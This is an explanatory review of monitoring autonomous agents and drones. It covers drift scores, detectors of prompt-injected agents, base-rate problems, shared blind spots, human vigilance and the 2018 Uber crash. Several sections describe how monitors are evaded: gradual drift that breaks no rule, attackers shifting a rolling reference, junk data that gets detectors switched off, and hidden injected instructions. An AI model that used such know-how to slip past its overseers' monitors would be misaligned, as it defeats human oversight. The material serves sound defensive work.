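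Raising an alarm early is harder. A monitor with two rules, based on how much a session loops and how few states it visits, raised its alarms 32% of the way through a SWE-agent session on average. It caught 95.5% of the failures (recall), and 85.9% of its alarms were real (precision). But 84.3% of all the sessions failed, so flagging every session would have scored slightly better on F1, which combines recall and precision (0.914 against 0.904). The published rates also imply that the monitor flagged about 84% of the successful sessions. A score computed at about the same point ranked failing sessions above successful ones with an AUROC of 66%, so the early calls contain some information, but too little for stopping an agent automatically.

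### Drift that breaks no rule

Many companies control agents with rules for single actions, such as a list of forbidden tools. Fernandez simulated agents that gradually changed their behaviour without breaking such rules. In one run, the rule checker recorded no violation even though the share of calls that only read data fell from 72% in the first 50 steps to 26% in the last 50, while the share that wrote or sent something rose from 20% to 70%.

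Fernandez's score has three parts:

*score* = 0.40 *T* + 0.35 *R* + 0.25 *L*

*T* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the current mix of tools and the mix at approval. The same calculation measures disagreement between two networks in an ensemble. If an agent goes from 80% reads and 20% writes to 40% reads and 60% writes, *T* is about 0.12. *R* is the average risk of the calls, on a scale set in advance, and *L* measures how far delegation depth has moved from its original level. The monitor smooths the result and raises an alarm at 0.20.

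Drift began at step 50 in each simulation. These are the delays from that point to the alarm:

| What changed | Run of 300 steps | Run of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tools | 206 steps | 744 steps |
| Depth of delegation | 80 steps | 286 steps |
| Mix of tools, including riskier ones | 208 steps | 752 steps |

The delays are longer in the second column, apparently because Fernandez spread the same change over more steps. In both columns, the first alarm for the mix of tools came after roughly 80% of the change had happened. The abstract gives a range of 9 to 258 steps after the start of drift, but the 258 is measured from the start of the run. The 9 comes from a test in n8n, a tool for automating workflows, with an alarm threshold of 0.30. In a third setting, built with the agent framework LangGraph, the delay averaged 126 steps.

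Fernandez also ran a rolling monitor, which compared the last 30 steps with the agent's own history. When the mix of tools drifted, the monitor's score rose to 0.388 at step 261 and then fell to 0.270 by the end, although the drift continued. Reference contamination would produce this pattern, but the fall took place over fewer than 40 steps of a single simulated run, so it may be partly due to chance.

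The study is a single-author preprint and relies largely on constructed drift. Even in LangGraph, a random procedure rather than a language model chose the tools, and Fernandez leaves tests on live agents to future work. Fernandez also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because the margin was narrow. In the run with the changed mix of tools, the score was already 0.15 during the first 50 steps and ended at only 0.22. The accompanying theorem correctly shows that no calculation based only on the rule checker's output can reveal such drift, but this is unsurprising because the output is the same with and without drift.

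### One alarm from many metrics

*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) proposes a broader monitor called Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM). It groups about 15 metrics, including delay, cost and user feedback, into five scores: efficiency, robustness, safety, interaction with people, and economic and environmental impact.

AMDM first measures how many standard deviations each metric is from its recent average, using a window of 80 observations. It combines these numbers into the five scores and compares each score with its own exponentially weighted average. Finally, it computes the Mahalanobis distance of all five scores together and raises an alarm if the squared distance exceeds 15.1, which would happen 1% of the time on normal data if the scores were Gaussian. This joint test can catch an unusual combination, such as a jump in efficiency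 with a drop in safety, even when neither change would be alarming alone.

Shukla simulated agents that drifted away from their goal and averaged the results over ten runs. Fixed thresholds on single metrics took 12.3 seconds to detect the drift and had a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. Moving averages alone took 9.8 seconds with 2.8% false alarms, and the joint distance alone took 10.1 seconds with 3.1%. AMDM took 5.6 seconds with 0.9% false alarms and added less than 3% to the workload.

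These results are hard to apply to real agents. A delay in seconds depends on how many events the simulation produces per second. Shukla's text also reports delays 2.3 to 3.9 seconds shorter than with fixed thresholds, but the delays above differ by 6.7 seconds. The study includes a log of 8,400 events from an assistant in real use, in which two people marked the anomalies, but reports no separate results for it. If 0.9% of the assistant's roughly 600 daily events caused false alarms, someone would have to examine about five false alarms a day.

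AMDM's references all follow recent data. With Shukla's default settings, the moving average would trail a steady drift by only three steps' worth of change, so AMDM suits fast changes better than slow ones. Neither AMDM nor Fernandez's score was designed for an agent that tries to keep its score low.

### When few sessions are bad

Tests with a realistic share of harmful sessions are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that 16% to 86% of the test samples were attacks or anomalies. Some tests contain only attacks or anomalies. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, reports that a small neural network caught 86–92% of the failures in two outside collections, taking 32 milliseconds for each. Abbasi and colleagues point out that those collections include no harmless sessions,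 so they can't be used to measure how many false alarms the network would raise. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) mentions an earlier detector that raised false alarms on two thirds of harmless data.

Abbasi and colleagues studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a tool returns, such as an email or a web page. They trained detectors on a benchmark of 12,536 artificial sessions and set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. They then calculated how many alerts would be real if 2% of sessions were attacked:

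| What the detector reads | AUROC | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as session length and variety of tools | 83.0% | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| The same, plus how often the agent calls each tool | 87.9% | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| General behaviour and the order of calls | 93.6% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |

The second detector would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, about 188 of them false. Its false alert rate depends heavily on the kind of harmless session. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary ones but 38.7% of a group chosen to be difficult. If all harmless sessions were of the difficult kind, only 3.9% of its alerts would be real.

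Abbasi and colleagues next applied the trained detectors to AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of five language models, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini. All of them did about as well as guessing, with AUROCs of 47–52%. When the researchers instead trained the detectors on other AgentDojo tasks, the AUROCs were 74–99.6%. But the best of these detectors, which read the full text, had probably learned little about hijacked agents. Five fixed phrases from the attackers' messages occur in 99.6% of AgentDojo's compromised sessions and in none of the harmless ones, so a detector can score this well just by recognising those phrases.

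One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did carry over. It has a language model compare each new action with the original request and the earlier actions, and flag any action that seems to serve another purpose. It would have a good chance of catching the address export in the refund log. Without training on either benchmark, it reached an AUROC of 93% on AgentDojo, although Meta had evaluated the monitor's instructions on that benchmark, which may have inflated the result. At a 2% attack rate, 9.6% of its alerts would correspond to real attacks with the open model Llama 3.3, and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It runs a large model on every step, so it might work best as the second stage of a cascade.

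### New tools, models and memories

An agent's tools change more often than a drone's sensors. To measure the effect, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of more and more tools from detectors trained on the artificial sessions:

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False alarms, all known | False alarms, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour | 83% | 83% | 28% | 28% |
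| Plus tool counts | 88% | 79% | 19% | 66% |
| Plus order of calls | 94% | 67% | 5% | 74% |

The best detector became the worst, and the ranking changed once about half of the calls used unknown tools, so a company that doubled its set of tools could be affected. The detector that uses the order of calls has a special symbol for unknown tools, but this symbol never occurred in training, so the detector's response to it was arbitrary and happened to resemble its response to an attack.

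A simple remedy is to hide some tool names during training. Abbasi and colleagues replaced 20% of them with the unknown symbol, and the detector then kept an AUROC of 79% with every name hidden, while its false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%. Thresholds remained a problem when the agent's field of work changed, for example from email to medicine. For a detector that reads the text of each step, and so has no symbol for unknown tools, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three new fields. In the other two new fields, the share of attacks it caught fell to 35% and 62%.

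A tool can also change while its name stays the same. Wang and colleagues describe a refund system in which one agent begins to return a field called "reason", but the next agent expects "refund reason code". The payment service rejects the request, and a third agent then fails to verify the refund. A monitor flags all three agents, though only the first has changed. Other changes may cause no errors. If a payment tool switched from dollars to cents, the agent could make the same calls with the same numbers and pay a hundredth of the right amount. This is a concept shift, and only a check of the outcome would detect it.

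Replacing the language model seems to change the order of tool calls less than one might expect. Cho and colleagues mapped the sessions of four models in a customer-service benchmark, and the models' separate maps had nearly the same states and shared most of their moves. A single map built from all four models' sessions also fitted each model perfectly, but this is weak evidence because such a map naturally contains each model's moves. However, when a failure predictor trained on one model was applied to another, its average AUROC fell from 88% to 79%. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026), which codes tool calls with a four-letter alphabet, also found patterns characteristic of particular models in 2,000 SWE-agent sessions. After a model update, a designer can probably keep the map but should measure the thresholds again.

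Many agents store notes from earlier tasks and read them later, so their behavior can change without any update. If the refund agent once noted that customers like quick refunds, it might start skipping the policy check months later. A designer can test for this by giving the agent the same request with and without the note. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a comparison, using several runs of each kind because an agent's choices vary by chance. *DriftGuard* (2026) divides changes in the next action into three types: a different tool, different arguments (such as another recipient or a missing filter), and a different set or order of calls. It compares actions by exact matching on a fixed format, which is cheaper and more reproducible than using a language model. Running the agent twice still roughly doubles the cost, so a company would probably test only a sample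 of requests.

Little research addresses such slow changes. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. Only 14 dealt mainly with whether a system stays valid over time, compared with 105 on how well it behaves in tests.

### Patterns across many agents

Some changes are too small to notice in one agent but are clear across a large group. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each handle 20 sessions a day, and a model update raises the share of sessions without a policy check from 2% to 3%. A single agent would skip the check 0.6 times a day on average instead of 0.4. The whole group would skip it 600 times instead of 400. The group's daily count normally varies with a standard deviation of about 20, so the change would be obvious within a day. One agent would need almost three years to handle as many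 sessions.

Pooling can also hide a problem. If one agent starts to skip the check in half of its sessions, its own count rises from almost none to ten, but an increase of about ten in the pooled total is well within normal variation. A company therefore needs both the pooled total and a separate count for each agent.

Other patterns appear only across sessions. Twenty agents might each refund $40 to the same bank account without any one session looking odd. To detect this, a monitor has to group calls by account instead of by agent. Wang and colleagues also describe agents that send one another so many messages that the system slows down, and agents that keep delegating a task until they reach a time limit. Each message or delegation can be reasonable by itself.

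*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a deployed pooled monitor. The system logs the version, inputs and outputs of every tool call, and a monitoring agent reviews the logs in batches to find drift "that no single trajectory would reveal". In one case, the agent found that a tool that had passed its tests before deployment was returning an unusually high share of positive results. Because the same tool always gives the same output for the same input, a change in the logs points to a change in the data or the environment. Such changes would be much harder to detect if the agents wrote new code for every task.

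### During the session or afterwards

OpenAI says it monitors its staff's coding agents with a system built on the model GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). After each session ends, the system reads the agent's tool calls and internal reasoning, looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules, and sends suspicious cases to people. Reviewing a whole session provides more evidence than checking partway through, and it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't prevent actions the agent takes during the session, such as sending an email.

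Wang and colleagues measured how much this timing matters. They gave an agent 32 small tasks, such as updating an order or publishing data, and ran each three times. In 72 of the 96 runs, they altered one of the agent's decisions, for example by making it select the wrong order. Without any intervention, half of the runs avoided unsafe operations. When a second program repaired failures after the run, 99% ended with the right result, but only half were safe, because a repair could not undo a change to the wrong customer's order. When a monitor could interrupt the agent as soon as it found an anomaly, 87.5% were safe.

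The monitor in that test flagged all 72 altered runs and none of the 24 others. With so few normal runs, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 12%. Artificial mistakes may also be easier to find than natural ones. In the runs that remained unsafe, the agent had done something irreversible before the monitor's next check. Calls that delete data, send messages or move money therefore need a check before they execute, even if the monitor reviews the agent's other calls later.

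## How monitors fail unnoticed, and how to test one that rarely fires

A monitor that raises no alarms may be watching a healthy agent, or it may be broken. Suppose a drone's monitor raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours when it works. A working monitor then has a 37% chance of staying silent for 1,000 hours, so that much silence is only weak evidence of a fault. An operator who initially put the chance of a broken monitor at 1% should raise it to only about 3%. After 5,000 silent hours the estimate should reach 60%, but by then the drone may have flown for years without protection, and the wait would be even longer if false alarms were rarer.

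### Shared blind spots

A monitor often uses the same camera, features or training images as the network it checks, so one unfamiliar condition can make both fail. Suppose the network misses 1% of obstacles and the monitor fails to catch 1% of those misses. If the two fail independently, one obstacle in 10,000 gets past both. But if a tenth of the network's misses have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, such as water on a shared lens, about one in 900 gets past. Even if the monitor caught all the remaining misses, one in 1,000 would still get past.

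A monitor and the component it checks can fail on the same inputs if they share a lens or training data, so engineers shouldn't estimate their joint failure rate by multiplying their separate rates. They have to run both on the same difficult inputs and count how often both fail. Shared training data are harder to spot than a shared lens, because two networks from different suppliers may have learned from the same public images.

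*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that parts can each pass verification and still fail together because their assumptions conflict. For example, a monitor might assume that images are at most a tenth of a second old, while the camera software guarantees only that they are at most half a second old.

### Stale thresholds and frozen data

A threshold can stop working well if the monitor's scores change after engineers set it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists changes in hardware, software, calibration and tasks among the reasons a safety claim can lapse during operation. Suppose scores on normal frames have a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is 3.09, which flags 0.1% of those frames. A software update then shrinks every score by a fifth. An event that used to produce an average score of 4 now produces 3.2, and the monitor flags 55% of its frames instead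 of 82%. False alarms also become rarer, so the update looks like an improvement.

A monitor can also miss that its input has stopped updating. If a camera driver crashes and the system keeps supplying the last good image, the monitor will keep scoring that image as normal. A check for consistency over time will also pass, because the images are identical.

### Attackers who move the reference

A monitor with a rolling reference can come to treat slow wear as normal, and an attacker can exploit the same weakness by supplying data that change gradually. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses a simple monitor of this kind, which accepts any observation within a fixed distance of the average of its reference data and then adds new observations to the reference. The paper assumes that the attacker knows how the monitor works and can add data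 but not alter existing data.

The monitor's memory makes a large difference. If the reference holds a limited number of observations, the attacker's effort grows in proportion to the distance the average has to move. If the reference keeps everything, each new observation counts for less, and an earlier result by Nelson and Joseph shows that the effort grows exponentially. Here are rough figures for a reference that starts with 1,000 observations and an attacker who supplies all the new ones:

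| Shift in the average | Limited to 1,000 observations | Keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,000 new observations | 1,700 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | 147,000 |
| 10 radii | 10,000 | 22 million |

Keeping everything also makes the monitor slow to adapt to legitimate changes.

Kloft and Laskov show that limiting the attacker's share of the data gives better protection, because honest observations keep pulling the average back. A simple calculation balancing the attacker's push against this pull implies that an attacker who supplies 5% of the data can shift the average by only about 5% of the radius, while one who supplies half can shift it by the full radius. A company whose refund agent learns from customers' requests could therefore cap how many requests from each customer enter the reference data.

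This protection weakens if the shifted monitor starts to reject legitimate observations, since rejected data no longer pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analyse a limit on false alarms. In practice, the monitor could stop updating its reference and alert a person when it rejects unusually many observations. Kloft and Laskov's experiments with real web traffic and recorded attacks supported the calculated limits and the protections.

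Robust statistics, such as the median, further reduce the influence of a minority. If the radius is 3 standard deviations, an attacker with 5% of the data can shift an average by about 0.16 standard deviations, but a median by only about 0.07. A median gives no protection against wear, which shifts every observation, or against an attacker who supplies most of the data. A fixed reference handles both, though someone may still be persuaded to replace it. Monitors that use different data also help, since the attacker then has to deceive all of them.

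Kloft and Laskov mention attacks that send junk data to cause so many false alarms that the operator turns the anomaly detector off.

### People who watch for rare events

Companies often rely on a person to catch what the monitor misses, but people also become less reliable when little happens. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied how long airborne radar operators should work in one shift (Shalev, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*). His volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

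Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that it typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the research since Mackworth's 1948 paper. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second break every five minutes greatly reduced it.

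People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a session. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, and many later experiments have replicated it. One of these, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found the effect when people searched for several targets at once. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They report that miss rates can rise from 10% to 30–40% when targets become rarer and nothing else changes.

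According to Caruso and colleagues, the main cause is that people demand more evidence before they report a target. People's ability to tell targets from other items doesn't consistently change. Raising a monitor's threshold has the same effect. If targets and harmless items differ by 2.56 standard deviations, a threshold halfway between them misses 10% of targets and flags 10% of harmless items. Raising the threshold by 0.9 standard deviations increases misses to 35% and cuts false alarms to 1.5%.

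The true effect may be smaller than the average, because the larger studies found smaller shifts. Few of the studies tested targets that appeared less than 1% of the time, so it is also uncertain how people perform when a fault occurs once in a million frames. Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though the rarity of targets is only one reason those jobs are difficult.

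*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation, based on a study of 60 people. The two explanations are hard to separate because, as Klein and Feltmate point out, a person who stops attending for a while reports fewer targets and raises fewer false alarms, which can look like a demand for more evidence. The distinction matters to a designer because breaks may restore attention but won't make faults seem more common.

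### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how several layers of protection failed together.

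The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. A monitor could have used the contradiction between these labels. Maximum braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped the car in time.

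Uber's self-driving system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before responding, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over, and not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision. Avoiding the crash then depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for nearly a third of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

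The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. It said people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and do worse when failures are rare. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

Uber had removed other safeguards. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking because their radar might interfere with Uber's sensors. Based on Volvo's simulations, those systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

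A camera recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. If an operator looks down for a third of a trip, a supervisor who checks ten random moments has about a 98% chance of seeing it. A single downward glance is weak evidence of inattention, but earlier in the trip that ended in the crash, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed cameras that alert the operator and supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo systems could stay on.

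### Heartbeats and routine flags

The simplest test of a monitor is a heartbeat, a message that the monitor sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If the messages stop, the agent switches to its fallback, so it no longer treats silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Lost messages can trigger the fallback needlessly. If the monitor sends ten messages a second and one in 1,000 is lost, reacting to a single loss would trigger the fallback every 100 seconds on average. Waiting for three consecutive losses reduces this to about once in three years, if losses are independent, and adds about 0.2 seconds of delay. Real losses tend to cluster, so an engineer should measure how often three in a row occur.

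A heartbeat shows that the program is running, but not that it receives fresh data. Each heartbeat message should therefore include the time and number of the latest camera frame. Since random noise makes every real image slightly different, two identical images in a row also suggest a frozen feed, even if the driver keeps adding new timestamps.

Scores too low to raise an alarm provide another test. A monitor that raises one false alarm in 1,000 hours can also count how many frames exceed a lower threshold. If 0.1% of normal frames should exceed it, a monitor that scores ten frames a second should count an average of 36 an hour. After the software update that shrank every score by a fifth, the count would drop to about two an hour, which someone could notice on the first day. Both tests use almost no computation and don't disturb the agent.

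### Planting faults and targets

A monitor can run on fresh data with well-behaved scores and still miss the events that matter. To test for this, engineers have to create such events. In fault injection, they introduce a fault, for example by covering a lens, delaying messages or adding three metres to a laser measurement. They can also create synthetic anomalies, for example by pasting a tree into a recorded image of open sky.

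Most of these tests can run on a copy of the monitor without disturbing the agent. But testing a copy doesn't show that an alarm reaches the controls, so some tests have to trigger the fallback on the agent itself. For example, engineers can safely feed a false obstacle to a drone hovering a metre above its pad and check that it lands. In all these tests, engineers must keep the planted data out of the monitor's reference data.

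Synthetic anomalies can be too easy to detect. A detector may respond to the sharp edge around a tree pasted into an image, much as detectors of hijacked agents learned to recognise five fixed phrases. Varying the strength of the anomaly reduces this problem. If the monitor catches the tree at every level of contrast except the lowest, the engineer learns where it stops working.

Airports test baggage screeners with planted targets. Threat-image projection adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and notifies the screener immediately after a correct detection that the threat was artificial. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

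In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary searches, and half of the students also received 50 planted targets, with feedback after each. Students found more of the real targets when they also received planted ones. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind grew with how often it was planted, and a kind that was never planted showed no benefit.

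A third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students. Planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68% to 76%. The students looked first at items resembling the target that was planted more often, but they didn't look at more items. A company that plants only guns may therefore improve the search for guns but not for explosives.

The results also suggest giving feedback only on planted targets. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every search makes people more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because it keeps confirming that there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on planted targets, and a further experiment suggests that the benefit comes from making targets seem more common. Their planted targets raised the share of searches with a target from 10% to 25%. A busy operator would tolerate much rarer planting more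 easily, but it is uncertain whether it would help as much.

### The rule of three

A clean test record only puts an upper limit on a monitor's miss rate. If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability that the monitor catches *n* independent planted events in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1%, it would catch 300 in a row 4.9% of the time, and with a higher miss rate, less often. So if a monitor catches all 300, we can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most about 1%.

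For any number of tests, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% requires 3,000 clean tests. One miss in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the engineer would then need about 470 tests in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 1%. If the engineer changes the monitor to fix the miss, the count starts again, because the earlier tests were run on a different monitor.

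The bound covers only the kinds of event tested, in the proportions tested. If the 300 tests consist of 75 each of fog, glare, missed trees and frozen images, the bound for each kind alone is 4%. There is no bound for kinds of event that nobody planted. The tests also have to be independent. 300 copies of one foggy image with slightly different brightness may provide little more evidence than a single copy.

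### Auditing what the monitor did not flag

Planted faults test only for problems that someone has imagined. An audit can find others by having a person examine a random sample of ordinary flights that raised no alarm. Suppose there are 10,000 such flights, and an auditor examines 300 and finds no missed problem. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the flights contain one, which could still be 100 flights. If real events occur on one flight in 1,000, the monitor could have missed all ten or so of them without the audit showing it. Random audits can therefore find common silent errors, but they are a poor way to measure how often a monitor misses rare ones.

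A company can find more problems with the same effort by auditing a larger share of the flights that the monitor scores highest. For example, it could audit 10% of the 1,000 highest-scoring flights and 1% of the other 9,000, or 190 flights in all. To estimate the total number of problems, it counts each one found in the first group as 10 and each one found in the second as 100. It should still audit the second group, because a monitor with a blind spot gives low scores to the events it misses.

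Auditors also search for rare targets, so they will miss some. If they overlook 30% of problems, 300 clean audits provide only as much evidence as 210 audits that miss nothing, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.4%. Adding flights with known problems to the sample measures the auditors' miss rate and may help keep it low.

### What the tests cost

Testing can reduce protection if the monitor can't watch the agent at the same time. Suppose a monitor breaks once in 10,000 hours in a way that its heartbeat doesn't reveal, and a test takes one minute. These are the shares of time without a working monitor:

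| Interval between tests | Testing | Broken but undiscovered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.7% | 0.005% | 1.7% |
| 18 hours | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.18% |
| 100 hours | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.52% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.002% | 5% | 5% |

The same square-root rule used for actuator tests gives the best interval between monitor tests. A drone that tests its monitor while charging loses no protection during the test, so it can test before every flight.

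Tests of people take longer to produce enough data. If an operator receives one planted alarm per working day, reaching 300 takes more than a year. Twenty operators together would reach 300 in 15 working days, but the result would describe the group, and one inattentive operator could go unnoticed. In the first two experiments by Becker and colleagues, planted targets also made people 8% and 6% slower to decide that nothing was there, although the third experiment found no slowdown.

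When operators are overloaded during an emergency, the company should suspend planted alarms until the emergency ends, because they take attention away from real ones. Operators should also not be able to tell that an alarm was planted until they have responded to it. Otherwise they may handle the tests perfectly but respond late to a real event.
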